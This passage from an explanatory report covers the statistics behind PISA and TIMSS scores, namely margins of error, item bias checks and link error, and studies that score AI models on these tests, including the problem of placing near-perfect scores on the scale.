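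The margin of error doesn't cover every problem with a sample, such as bias from missing responses. In Scotland, the pupils who took part had slightly better school records than the full sample, and 14% were eligible for free school meals, compared with 16% of the full sample. The Scottish Government considered these differences small. Incomplete responses from American schools were a more serious problem. Chalkbeat reports that the OECD could neither rule out bias nor determine its direction.

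### Comparing countries

To compare two countries, analysts need the standard error of the difference between their averages, which is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If both averages have a standard error of 3.2, the difference has one of about 4.5, and the averages must be about 9 points apart to differ significantly at the 95% level. Checking whether the countries' confidence intervals overlap can miss a significant difference. Here each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the intervals overlap even if the averages are 10 points apart.

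In the PISA 2025 science results, the United Kingdom scored 511 points, New Zealand 509 and Finland 504. According to the OECD, the United Kingdom was significantly ahead of Finland, but New Zealand was not significantly different from either. "Not significantly different" means that the data don't show which country is ahead. It can't mean "equal", because then the United Kingdom and Finland would be equal too.

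Even when two countries have the same score, it's also possible for only one of them to be significantly different from a third. England had 516 points, and New Zealand and Australia both had 509. According to *PISA 2025* (2026), the UK Government's national report for England, Australia was significantly below England but New Zealand was not. The report explains that sample sizes and rounding can cause this. Suppose the standard error was 2.8 for England, 2.5 for New Zealand and 1.8 for Australia. A 7-point gap with England would then be significant for Australia, which would need a gap of at least 6.5 points, but not for New Zealand, which would need 7.4. At the lower end of the table, Zambia's 337 points were not significantly different from the Palestinian Authority's 359 or Rwanda's 317. Kenya had 335 points and was significantly different from both the Palestinian Authority and Rwanda,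 presumably because its average was much more precise than Zambia's.

Ranks are even less certain than scores. Lithuania was 22nd in science with 488 points, but the OECD could not separate it statistically from any of the systems between 20th and 29th place. Its national agency gave its position as that range, The Northern Voices reports. A country's rank can also fall because new participants do better, even if its own students perform as well as before. Comparisons with earlier rounds are also subject to link error, the uncertainty that comes from changes to the test.

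### How much depends on the background data

One objection to using background data is that a country's results then depend partly on what students say about themselves and their homes. Two students can give exactly the same answers and get different estimates, which would be indefensible in a school examination. The student whose answers pointed to 560 and whose background predicted 480 had a combined estimate of 544. A classmate with the same answers, but whose background predicted 540, would get 556.

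The objection is strongest for subjects in which a student took no test. In PISA 2022, students generally answered items in only two subjects, but all students in the main sample received plausible values in reading, mathematics and science. A student who had no science items got science values based on the questionnaire and on answers in the other subjects. The OECD calls such values "model-dependent".

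These values are much less certain than those of tested students. Suppose that among students with the same background, science and mathematics proficiency correlate at 0.8, and that the other figures are as before. If we knew only a student's background, the standard deviation for science would be 80 points. A mathematics test would reduce it to about 56, and a science test alone to 36.

The programmes reply that nobody is treated unfairly, because plausible values are a tool for estimating group results, not individual scores. Bezirhan and von Davier argue that the background data improve those results. A country's expected average is the same with or without the background data, but comparisons between groups are less biased with these data, as earlier research has shown mathematically and in simulations. The OECD adds that the greater uncertainty about untested subjects makes a student's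 ten values differ more, so the margin of error includes this uncertainty.

This is a good answer for country averages. The regression is based on each country's own students, so it raises some students' scores and lowers others' by amounts that balance out. Science items are also assigned at random, so the students who take them are representative of those who don't. Having students from richer homes doesn't in itself raise a country's average, because the model compares students only with others in the same country.

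Plausible values are less reliable for studying relationships between proficiency and something the model leaves out. Suppose a researcher later links the PISA data to a register of pet owners, and that owners' true science proficiency is 10 points higher than other students', for reasons unrelated to anything in the model. The plausible values would show no gap among students without science items and a gap of about 8 points among those with them. If half the students took science items, the researcher would find an overall gap of about 4 points instead of 10. Including almost the whole questionnaire in the model makes this problem less common, but the components that analysts drop may contain something that matters to a particular study.

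Plausible values are reliable for groups only if the model is right, as the OECD acknowledges. The ten sets don't test this, because they all come from the same model and would share its mistakes. The model assumes that the abilities of students with the same background follow a bell curve. Bezirhan and von Davier note that real populations can be lopsided or have more extreme students than a bell curve predicts. The TIMSS analysts drop this assumption when they calibrate the items, but they need it for the latent regression. If it is wrong, results for the strongest and weakest students are most at risk, especially in subjects where many students answered no items.

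## How do the programmes check that a question works the same in every country and every cycle?

The shared items in PISA and TIMSS can link different booklets only if each item is equally difficult, and separates stronger from weaker students equally well, for every group that takes it. Specialists call this *measurement invariance*. An item that is harder for one group than for another group of equal proficiency shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF.

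Suppose a mathematics item has a difficulty of 0 on the Rasch scale in every country except one, where a translator replaced a common word with a rare one and raised the difficulty to 0.8. Students with a proficiency of 0 have a 50% chance of answering correctly elsewhere, but only a 31% chance in this country. For students with a proficiency of 1, the chances are 73% and 55%. This gap between students of equal proficiency is called differential item functioning (DIF). A low percentage of correct answers would not by itself reveal it, since the country's students might be weaker at mathematics.

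If the test has 20 items of similar difficulty and the other 19 work normally, one such mistranslation lowers the country's average θ by only about 0.8/20, or 0.04. That is 4 points on the scale used in the earlier examples, where one unit of θ is 100 points. The effects of several items that disadvantage the same country would add up, while items that favour it would offset them.

### Looking for faulty items

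PISA's national teams translate the items from English and French source versions, and linguists check the translations. Some faults still show up only in students' answers, so for 2022 the OECD's analysts calculated simple statistics for every item, for each country and each language within a country. These included the percentage of correct answers, the share of students who skipped the item, and the correlation between success on the item and success on the block of items around it. The analysts also compared reused items with earlier rounds and sent the results to the countries for review. Odd results in one place may mean that the item has a technical fault or that markers misunderstood the scoring rules.

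TIMSS analysts do a similar review before they calibrate the items. Fishbein and colleagues report examining each item's statistics in every country and looking for changes since 2019 in the items used in both rounds.

Such reviews are good at finding gross errors. To detect DIF, PISA's analysts also compare students of equal proficiency.

### PISA's measure of misfit

PISA treats each language version within a country as a separate group. A mistake in the French version of the Swiss test, for instance, would not affect students who took the test in German. In 2022 the computer-based tests of reading, mathematics and science had 116 such groups.

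For each item and group, the analysts compare two curves. One is the model's curve, which gives the expected chance of success at each level of θ. The other shows how often the group's students at that level actually succeeded. Nobody knows a student's exact θ, so the program spreads each student over several values, in proportion to how probable they are. The *root mean square deviation*, or RMSD, summarises the distance between the curves:

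RMSD = √( ∫ [P_obs(θ) − P_exp(θ)]² f(θ) dθ )

P_obs is the observed success rate, P_exp is the rate the model predicts, and f(θ) describes how the group's students are distributed along the scale. The formula squares the gap between the two rates at each level of θ, averages the squares over the group's students, and takes the square root. If the gap were 10 percentage points at every level, the RMSD would be 0.10.

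For the mistranslated item, the gap is 19 percentage points at a θ of 0 and smaller for very weak and very strong students. If proficiency in that country has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the RMSD is about 0.16. PISA's final limit is 0.12, so the analysts would flag the item. If the rare word had added only 0.5 to the difficulty, the RMSD would be about 0.10 and the item would pass.

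The analysts also calculate the mean deviation, which averages the gaps without squaring them and so shows their direction. It is −0.16 for the mistranslated item. If an item in another country were unusually hard for weak students and unusually easy for strong ones, the gaps could cancel out. The mean deviation would then be close to zero, but the RMSD would still be large.

The RMSD can miss a faulty item when a country's students are far from the item's difficulty. Suppose the same mistranslation occurred in a country where proficiency averages −2. Most students there would have failed the item anyway, so the two curves are close together where most of the students are. The RMSD is only about 0.09, and the item passes. The fault also does less harm in that country, as long as the test has enough easy items to measure its students well.

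### Separate parameters for some groups

The OECD's analysts calculate the RMSD several times. In the first calibration for 2022, they gave each new item the same parameters in all groups. Reused items kept their parameters from the previous round, including any that applied only to particular groups. If an item's RMSD in a group was above 0.4, which was rare, the analysts dropped the item for that group. If it was lower but still above the current limit, they estimated separate parameters for the group, provided at least 250 of its students had answered the item. They then repeated the process with progressively lower limits, down to 0.12.

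A group whose answers are far out of line pulls the common curve towards itself, which can make other groups seem out of line too. Starting with a high limit reduces this effect because it catches the worst cases first.

The software is also designed to keep the number of exceptions small. If an item is unusually hard in three groups, the program first estimates one set of parameters for all three, and separates them only if that set fits badly. After the last calibration, the analysts dropped an item for a group if its RMSD stayed at 0.18 or above even with separate parameters, if its discrimination was below 0.1, or if its difficulty was more than 5 units from zero. They also removed nine items for all groups: six in creative thinking and one each in mathematics, reading and financial literacy.

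An item with separate parameters in one country still helps to show which of that country's students are more proficient, but not how the country compares with others. If the country's students did badly on the item, the model now attributes this to the item and not to them. The OECD prefers separate parameters to deleting the item or keeping a common curve that fits badly, because they make measurement more precise without introducing bias.

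The limit of 0.12 is a compromise between fit and comparability. With a lower limit, the curves would fit each group better, but fewer items would have the same parameters everywhere. The OECD supports its choice by citing Joo and colleagues, who found that 0.12 best balanced the two.

*Some thoughts on analytical choices in the scaling model for test scores* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2022) reports that a later study by Joo and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of PISA's items would count as misfitting at the usual limits. The other items would keep their international parameters. They may still differ in difficulty between countries, because an item can pass even when it is 10 percentage points harder in one country than the model predicts.

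### One set of parameters in TIMSS

TIMSS makes no such exceptions. Fishbein and colleagues gave each item one set of parameters for all countries and let only the students' proficiency differ between countries. PIRLS, a reading test for fourth-graders that the IEA also runs, follows the same rule.

The TIMSS analysts also calculate RMSDs, but for all countries together, with separate values for 2019 and 2023. They look for items whose RMSD is unusually large compared with the other items', rather than applying a fixed limit. In 2023 they found the ten new multiple-choice items that needed a guessing floor this way. An item that works differently in only one of some thirty countries hardly affects the combined RMSD, so TIMSS has to rely mainly on the earlier review of each country's results to find such items.

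If neither programme's first review catches an item that was mistranslated in one country, the error would lower that country's TIMSS score by a few points. In PISA, analysts would give the item separate parameters for that country, and its score would barely change. If the item were instead hard there because schools teach the topic later than schools elsewhere, TIMSS would count the poor results as lower proficiency in mathematics, while PISA would largely disregard them.

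### The dispute over PISA's earlier method

Until 2012, PISA also used one set of parameters for all countries, with the Rasch model. Its analysts ignored DIF unless they could trace it to a technical problem such as a translation error.

The best-known criticism of this approach came from the statisticians Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen in *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness* (2014). They reanalysed the PISA 2006 reading data and found strong evidence that the Rasch model did not fit, and very strong evidence of DIF. They also checked whether countries kept their ranks on different subsets of the items, and under models that corrected some of these flaws. They concluded that the results did not support PISA's claim that its rankings were robust.

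Country rankings can be right even when the model fits the data poorly. Robitzsch compared eleven models for the PISA 2009 data and found that the choice of model had little effect on most countries' averages.

This doesn't answer the criticism about DIF, because a better curve doesn't help if an item's difficulty depends on the country. Reading was also a minor subject in 2006, with fewer items than science, so each reading item had more influence on the result.

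In 2015, PISA changed both features that Kreiner and Christensen had criticised. It replaced the Rasch model with the two-parameter model and allowed separate item parameters for some groups. Robitzsch and Lüdtke consider allowing separate parameters a mistake.

### Is DIF an error or part of what the test measures?

Robitzsch and Lüdtke object that PISA decides by statistics alone which items to treat as exceptions. An item that is hard because it was mistranslated can have the same RMSD as one that is hard because students haven't learned the topic, but only the second kind of difficulty reflects mathematical proficiency. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would have experts review the flagged items and exclude only those that are hard for reasons unrelated to proficiency.

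They also argue that PISA compares different pairs of countries on different items. Suppose a test has 100 items. Country A has its own parameters for the first ten, country B for the next ten, and country C for none. The comparison between A and B then uses 80 items, while A and C share 90 and B and C share a different 90. If the excluded items are mostly about one topic, that topic counts less in some comparisons than in others.

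A deeper problem is that DIF is always relative. Suppose one country's students do as well as Danish students on half the items and 0.8 units worse on the other half. One analyst could conclude that the two countries are equally proficient and the second half of the test is unfairly hard for that country. Another could conclude that the country is 0.8 units weaker and the first half is unfairly easy for it. Both explanations fit the answers, and the same ambiguity can arise when comparing two AI models.

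PISA's method assumes *partial invariance*, which means that most items work the same way everywhere and a few clearly do not. If this holds, the majority of items provide a sensible reference point. In the data Robitzsch and Lüdtke examined, however, the differences often follow a bell curve. Many items are slightly easier or harder in a given country, a few are much easier or harder, and no clear boundary separates normal items from exceptions.

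They would therefore leave the items in and widen the margin of error. In their view, the items in a test are a sample from a larger pool of possible items, just as the students are a sample from a country's population. A different selection of items would have given each country a slightly different average. For the Rasch model, they calculate the standard error from this source as

LE = τ / √I

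where I is the number of items and τ is the standard deviation of the DIF effects in that country. If τ is 0.4 and the test has 64 items, the error is 0.05, or 5 points. Combined with an ordinary standard error of 3.2 points, it gives a total of √(3.2² + 5²), or about 5.9. Testing more students would reduce only the 3.2.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke point out that nobody removes students whose answers don't fit the model from the sample, since the remaining students would no longer represent the country. They see no reason to treat items differently.

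This comparison is helpful but inexact, because PISA selects its students at random, while experts choose the items according to a plan. The formula covers only the chance variation between selections of items, so it won't show whether the plan favours what some countries teach. Leaving a mistranslated item in the test also penalises a country for an error its students didn't make.

The OECD's claim that separate parameters introduce no bias is true if the DIF comes from a fault in the item. If the DIF comes from a real weakness among the country's students, separate parameters make the country look better than it is. The RMSD cannot distinguish these cases, so there is a strong case for expert review whichever scaling method PISA uses. Robitzsch and Lüdtke add that earlier studies found that the treatment of DIF can change countries' averages.

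### Linking one round to the next

To measure change, the programmes also need items that work the same way from one round to the next. An item can become easier because schools have begun to teach its topic, or because students have seen it before, which is one reason to keep reused items secret.

PISA holds the parameters of reused items at their earlier values. The practice dates from 2015, when, according to the OECD, analysts jointly calibrated the data from all rounds to date and put every item on a common scale for its subject. In 2022, reading and science had no new items, so the old parameters determined the scale, and analysts estimated new parameters only for groups in which an item no longer fitted.

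TIMSS instead re-estimates the parameters by calibrating the new data together with data from the previous round. For the eighth grade in 2023, Fishbein and colleagues used data from 31 countries, 20 of which had comparable data from both years, and gave each country equal weight within each year. They then plotted each shared item's observed success rates as two curves, one per year, to check whether the item still worked the same way.

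The joint calibration produces a new θ scale. To convert it into TIMSS points, the analysts use the countries that took part in both rounds. Their 2019 students now have two sets of results: the published ones, in points, and the re-estimated ones, in units of θ. For eighth-grade mathematics, the first set of plausible values gives these figures:

| 2019 results | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
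| Published, in points | 513.285 | 99.694 |
| Re-estimated, in units of θ | 0.39222 | 0.81144 |

Both rows describe the same students, so a spread of 0.81144 units must equal a spread of 99.694 points. One unit of θ is therefore worth

99.694 / 0.81144 = 122.86 points

The means must match as well, which gives the constant:

513.285 − 122.86 × 0.39222 = 465.10

The analysts then use these two numbers to convert the 2023 students' results. For example, if those students averaged 0.35 on the new scale, their mean would be 508.1 points, about 5 points lower than in 2019.

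The analysts repeat the calculation for each of the five sets of plausible values, and the number of points per unit of θ varies from 122.9 to 125.3. In fourth-grade mathematics, a unit equals only about 85 points. The unit is arbitrary in each calibration, so the lower figure doesn't mean that fourth-graders are more alike.

TIMSS links each round only to the one before, so errors can build up from round to round. If each of the seven links had an independent error of 1 point, a comparison between 2023 and 1995 would have a link error of about 2.6 points. PISA avoids repeated conversions by keeping the old parameters, but its trends are reliable only if those parameters are still right.

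### Link error

The formula for TIMSS matches the mean and standard deviation of all the linking countries combined, but it can't match every country exactly. As a result, countries' re-estimated averages for 2019 differ slightly from their published ones, by up to four points in a few cases. These differences measure *link error*, the uncertainty that linking the tests adds to comparisons over time. Fishbein and colleagues acknowledge that TIMSS doesn't currently include link error in its published standard errors.

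Suppose a country's average has a standard error of 3 points in each of two rounds. Without link error, the change between the rounds has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points, and must exceed 8.3 points to be significant. With a link error of 2 points, the standard error rises to 4.7 points and the change must exceed 9.2 points. TIMSS may therefore report some small changes as significant when they are not.

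PISA estimates link error by comparing countries' averages for an earlier round under two calibrations, the original one and a later one that also uses data from the new round. Its analysts adjust the two sets of results to have the same overall mean, so only differences between countries remain. Suppose five countries' averages change by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 points. The standard deviation of these changes, 2 points, would be a natural estimate of the link error.

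The OECD uses a different measure of spread, called Sn, so that one unusual country can't dominate the result. For each country, the analysts find the median distance between its change and the others', then take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.1926. In the example this gives 2.4 points. If the last country's change were 12 instead of 3, the standard deviation would rise above 5, but Sn would still be 2.4. But the OECD publishes only one link error per subject for each pair of rounds, so the country that moved by 12 points would get the same margin as the others, although its trend is clearly less certain.

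The OECD published the 2025 results before its technical report for that round, according to its *Reader's guide*, but the results suggest that link error is not negligible. In science, the average of 35 OECD countries fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025, which the OECD does not consider significant. If each country's average had a standard error of 3 points in both rounds, the change in the 35-country average would have a standard error of 0.7 points, and a fall of 3 would easily be significant. A link error of 1.5 points, which does not shrink with averaging over countries, would raise the standard error to about 1.7. The fall would then have to exceed 3.3 points to be significant.

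An error of this size is too small to explain the declines of 9 points in mathematics and 14 in reading, or the largest national changes, such as Latvia's fall of 45 points in reading. It matters most for averages over many countries, where the other errors are small.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke doubt that PISA's present method of calculating link error measures the right thing. Up to 2012, the OECD calculated link error from changes in the difficulty of the shared items between rounds. This left out the effect of country DIF but reflected the choice of shared items. Under the present method, link error depends on how much the item parameters change when analysts recalibrate the old data. If analysts assumed that no parameters had changed, the two calibrations would be identical and the link error would be zero. The trends would still be uncertain, because a different selection of items would have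 given different trends.

New items can create an apparent trend even if every shared item works perfectly. Suppose a country's students are exactly as proficient as in the previous round, but half the items are new and are 0.1 units harder for them than for equally proficient students elsewhere. The country's average then falls by about 0.05 units, or 5 points. The risk is particularly high in PISA when a subject becomes the main one and gets many new items, as mathematics did in 2022.

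Robitzsch and Lüdtke would reduce the risk by calculating trends from the shared items alone. They find that country DIF is fairly stable over time. An item that was unusually hard for a country's students in one round is usually hard for them in the next, so its effect cancels out when analysts subtract one result from the other. In their analyses and simulations, such trends were more precise when a test had many items that appeared in only one round. However, the trend would no longer equal the difference between the two published averages, which most readers would calculate for themselves.

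## What happens when AI systems are given PISA and TIMSS questions?

To put an AI model on the PISA or TIMSS scale, researchers need items they are free to use and the item parameters estimated from students' answers. Both programmes keep the items they reuse secret, so researchers have had to work with old items that the organisers released. The published studies tested no models later than 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the studies show where a scale made for schoolchildren stops working for AI models.

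### The OECD's first tests

The OECD started by giving PISA items to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT, and counting the correct answers. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports the mathematics results, and its *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* reports the reading and science results.

| Subject | GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 15-year-olds |
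|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% | lower than both models |
| Science | 66% | 84% | lower than both models |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% | 51% |

The percentages don't show how many PISA points separated the students from the models, or which countries' students GPT-4 would have matched in mathematics. To find out, researchers have to estimate the models' proficiency on the students' scale.

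### TIMSS mathematics on the students' scale

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen gave language models TIMSS questions in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*. They object that AI developers often compare models with "humans" without testing a representative sample of any population. The human figure for MMLU, for example, comes from crowd workers. A suitable school test needs a clearly defined population, public items, and either published item parameters or the students' answers. Among tests of academic proficiency, they knew of only two that met all three conditions without special arrangements: certain rounds of TIMSS and of PIRLS, the IEA's reading test.

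They chose eighth-grade mathematics from TIMSS 2011, in which 56 countries and regions took part, typically with about 4,000 students each. Of the 88 items the IEA had released, 48 were multiple-choice, 30 were open questions scored right or wrong, and 10 allowed partial credit. In one item, students have to find the number that makes □/21 equal to 4/14. More than a third of the items include a picture or diagram, so the researchers picked four models that accept images: OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen-VL-Max.

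The researchers prompted each model to identify the type of question, reason step by step, and guess if uncertain. Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers, so they also wrote ten variants of the prompt, for example with a heading in capitals or the bullet points in a different order, and each model took the test 11 times. They marked the answers by hand, using the official TIMSS scoring guide.

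Fang and colleagues took the difficulty, discrimination and guessing parameters from the TIMSS database without re-estimating them. For each run, a program found the θ that made the model's right and wrong answers most probable, which is called the *maximum-likelihood estimate*. They combined the 11 estimates into one, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The students' scores came from the same database, so both groups were on one scale. This assumes that item parameters estimated from students also fit AI models, which the researchers call debatable.

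GPT-4V came first, ahead of the average of every student population, both in percent correct and on the TIMSS scale. Below it, the order changed somewhat:

| | Rank by percent correct | Rank by estimated proficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese Taipei | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 9 | 8 |
| Hungary | 12 | 17 |
| Armenia | 13 | 29 |
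| Qwen-VL-Plus | 31 | 22 |

Most of the changes near the top are small. The researchers had expected this, because the IEA had already removed poor items, and weighting makes little difference when all the items are good. They would expect larger changes with an ordinary AI benchmark, whose items nobody has checked this way.

The researchers attach more importance to the margins of error. GPT-4V was significantly ahead of South Korea in percent correct (p < 0.01) but not on the TIMSS scale (p = 0.24), and they reject the claim of superhuman performance on the basis of item response theory. This conclusion is too strong, since a non-significant difference leaves open which of the two is ahead. Even a clear lead over the average Korean eighth-grader would not have made GPT-4V superhuman.

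The margins of error for the models' scores are probably too small. If one run has a standard error of 30 points, combining 11 independent runs reduces it to 9, but if the errors were exactly the same in every run, it would still be 30. All 11 runs used the same 88 items, and a model that misreads a diagram once is likely to misread it again. In one run, Gemini-Pro-Vision had to read a point off a number line and chose the option closest to 27, apparently without locating the point. We would learn little from ten more attempts at that item about how well it reads other number lines.

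### PISA-Bench and its 800-point limit

*PISA-BENCH* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for models that accept images, built from 122 released PISA items from 2012 and earlier, all of which include a picture. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rephrased questions and wrote any missing answer options. GPT-4 translated the English text into German, French, Italian, Spanish and Chinese, but the pictures stayed in English. Native speakers checked 50 translated items per language and found some errors, but none that they classed as critical.

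The researchers tested 19 models and had another language model judge the answers. GPT-4o did best, with 71% correct in English and an average of 68% across the six languages. Most models did worse on the translated questions, and questions about space and geometry were particularly hard.

They also estimated PISA scores, using the Rasch model. The OECD has published difficulties for only some of the items, so these scores depend on a small part of the benchmark. To keep the calculation stable, the researchers limited θ to values between −3 and 3, or about 200 to 800 PISA points. Here are four of the models, with American students for comparison:

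| English version | Correct, all items | Mathematics score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 576 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.4% | 593 | 718 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.9% | 632 | 800 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.1% | 526 | 800 |
| US students, 2012 | – | 481 | 498 |

GPT-4o scored 800 in reading in all six languages. This was the highest score the researchers allowed, so the scores can't show whether it reads German as well as English. If students' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, only about one student in 740 reaches 800. But the researchers set this maximum by limiting scores to 3 standard deviations above the average. With a limit of 4, the same answers could have scored up to 900.

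No model scored between 718 and 800 in reading in any language. With so few items, one or two answers could account for that gap. The mathematics scores are also rough. Claude 3.5 Haiku is 56 points ahead of GPT-4o, although it answered fewer questions correctly across the whole benchmark.

Haller and colleagues call the scores indicative and warn against using them to claim that models match students on the full PISA test. They also write that the models did worse than students in mathematics, but their own figures don't support this. When tested in English, 11 of the 19 models scored higher than American students did in any of the rounds they list. The question difficulties are also a problem, because the OECD estimated them from students who saw the original questions, and rewording a question or adding answer options can make it easier or harder.

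### Why a perfect score has no place on the scale

Suppose a test has 40 items, all with a difficulty of 0. Under the Rasch model, the formula used earlier for Ana and Ben becomes θ = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of correct answers. If an AI system answers all 40 items correctly, P is 1 and the formula divides by zero. No finite θ fits best, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more probable. That probability is 14% at a θ of 3, 76% at 5 and 99.8% at 10. The two-parameter and three-parameter models have the same problem.

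Scores just below the maximum are finite but imprecise. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of θ is

SE = 1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over all items)

Specialists call P(1 − P) the *information* an item provides. It is greatest when the test-taker has a 50% chance of success and approaches zero when success is almost certain.

| Correct answers out of 40 | Estimated score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
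| 20 | 500 | 32 |
| 30 | 610 | 37 |
| 36 | 720 | 53 |
| 38 | 794 | 73 |
| 39 | 866 | 101 |
| 40 | no finite estimate | – |

In the middle of the scale, one more correct answer adds about 10 points, but going from 38 to 39 correct answers adds 72. With a limit of 800 points, as in PISA-Bench, test-takers with 39 and 40 correct answers would get the same score, so the limit can affect models that still make mistakes.

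PISA and TIMSS get a finite result even for students with perfect scores, because analysts also use the distribution of proficiency among similar students. We could do the same for an AI model by assuming its proficiency comes from a bell curve, but the choice of curve would largely determine the score. If we assume an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the most probable score after 40 correct answers is 765. With a standard deviation of 200, it is 873. Analysts can estimate the curve for a student from thousands of others in the same country, but an AI model has no obvious comparison group.

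Reporting a lower bound is better. A test-taker below 755 points would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 40 items right, so "at least 755" is a reasonable summary of a perfect score on this test. Reporting 800 implies more precision than the answers support.

### Models far above the test

A longer test would raise the lower bound, but it would do little to separate models far above that bound. Suppose one model's true proficiency is 1,000 points and another's is 1,100. The first has a 76% chance of a perfect score on the 40 items, and the second has a 91% chance. On 1,000 such items, the first would make about 7 mistakes and the second about 2. Each item gives about 1/38 as much information about the first model as it would about an average student.

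At this level, faults in the test can matter more than proficiency. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of the items, a perfect model loses 10 points out of 1,000, more than either model would lose through its own mistakes. An error rate of 1% is realistic for AI benchmarks. Fang and colleagues report that GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, has an error rate that its creators put at less than 2%. Marking errors and badly reproduced pictures have the same effect.

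Real tests contain harder items than this example, so the trouble starts at a higher level. Researchers could also switch to tests for older students. Fang and colleagues have prepared 40 mathematics and 39 physics items from TIMSS Advanced 2008, a test for students in their final year of secondary school who had taken advanced courses in these subjects. However, researchers would have to link the two tests before they could put the results on the eighth-grade scale, and the best models would soon reach the top of the harder test too.

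There seem to be no published results for this year's leading models on PISA or TIMSS items, but we can be fairly sure that they would answer nearly all of them correctly. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, was already ahead of every national average on the TIMSS items. Newer models are improving rapidly on questions that most adults can't answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. A test for eighth-graders could still reveal a weakness in reading diagrams, but it can no longer rank these models by mathematical proficiency.

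### Using the whole world as the reference group

Even when a test is hard enough, the result depends on which humans the models are compared with. A model may score far above the average 15-year-old but below the average engineer. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world's population, including small children and people with dementia, as the single reference group.

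They start from an existing system called ADeLe, which has 18 scales for what an item demands of a test-taker, such as quantitative reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. A language model reads each item and rates it on every scale, from level 0 to level 5 or above, following written descriptions. The levels are supposed to reflect how many people could solve the item. If p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, then

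level = −log₁₀(p)

An item is at level 1 if 10% of people can solve it, level 2 if 1% can, and level 5 if only one in 100,000 can. In principle, such a scale extends far above the average student.

Nobody has given these items to a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers ask language models to estimate p. Their data include 64 PISA items that need no picture, 300 TIMSS questions, and items from the reasoning test ICAR, the British health study UK Biobank and an AI benchmark called ReliabilityBench. (They date the PISA data to 2009 but cite the technical report for 2006.) In one PISA item, which 19% of students solved, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a formula. The researchers give the model the item, this percentage and a description of the students, and ask what share of all people would succeed, taking into account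 age, schooling, forgetting and health.

To check whether language models can make such adjustments, the researchers gave them the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country's students, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which was known. The average errors of the five language models were:

| Test | Language models' estimates | Subgroup's rate, left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
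| ICAR | 3–4 percentage points | 7 |
| PISA | 9–11 | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12–16 | 13 |

On ICAR, the language models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, the best of the five was hardly better than making no adjustment, and three were worse. The correlation between their estimates and the actual pattern of difficulty was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this as evidence that the method fails in a predictable way, where culture and curriculum are far from those the language models handle best. But this is a serious weakness in a method for estimating what the whole world can do, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

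The real task is also harder than the check, because it extends results from 15-year-olds to everybody, while the check only extends them from one country's students to all students. The real task has no correct answer to compare the estimates with, and the language models' estimates differ. On the PISA items, DeepSeek V3.1's estimates for the world appear to differ from the students' success rates by 13 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1's by 33.

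The researchers then compared the estimates with the levels that the descriptions had assigned. If the system were right, each step up would reduce the share of successful people by a factor of 10. The actual factors were very different:

| What the item demands | Reduction per level |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
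| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

An AI model that rises from level 2 to level 4 in quantitative reasoning would seem to have reached a level that 100 times fewer people reach. According to the new figures, the factor is only about 3. The same level on two of the original scales therefore doesn't mean that the abilities are equally rare, and this probably holds even if the estimates are rough.

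The exact factors are much less certain. The researchers fitted each one to the average difficulty at no more than five levels, and hard items were scarce. For social reasoning, difficulty appeared to fall as the level rose, probably because there were so few items. If only one person in 100,000 could solve an item, a sample of 400,000 would contain about four who could. PISA and TIMSS samples are too small to place such items on the scale, so the levels that matter most for today's best models depend on extrapolation.

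### The OECD's move from test scores to described levels

The OECD itself no longer relies on PISA items to measure AI. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says standardised human tests are mainly useful for inspiring new tests for AI. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are five-level scales in nine areas, instead combine benchmark results, competitions and expert judgement. A rating is the highest level at which AI performs reliably, and level 5 means AI can do everything humans can in that area.

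This avoids the problem of perfect scores because experts can describe a level before anybody has a test for it, but without a test, their judgement has to replace measurement. In the 2024 ratings, large language models reached level 3 in language but only level 1 in problem solving, where older rule-based programs reached level 2. The OECD postponed rating models trained to reason at length, such as o3, until the next edition.

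The OECD planned a first update for early 2026. In a separate 2026 paper, it applied the indicators to the labour market. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the paper compares AI's capabilities in the nine areas with what different occupations require and introduces an "AI Capability Gap Index". The indicators still lack good tests at the higher levels. The OECD planned a 2026 workshop to decide where new tests or competitions would help most, and intends to start developing them in 2027.

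## Can item response theory be fitted to the answers of AI models?

The PISA and TIMSS scales use item difficulties estimated from students' answers, and those difficulties may be wrong for AI models. Researchers can instead calibrate the items on AI models' answers, but they first have to decide whether to treat each model as a country or as a student.

### Country or student

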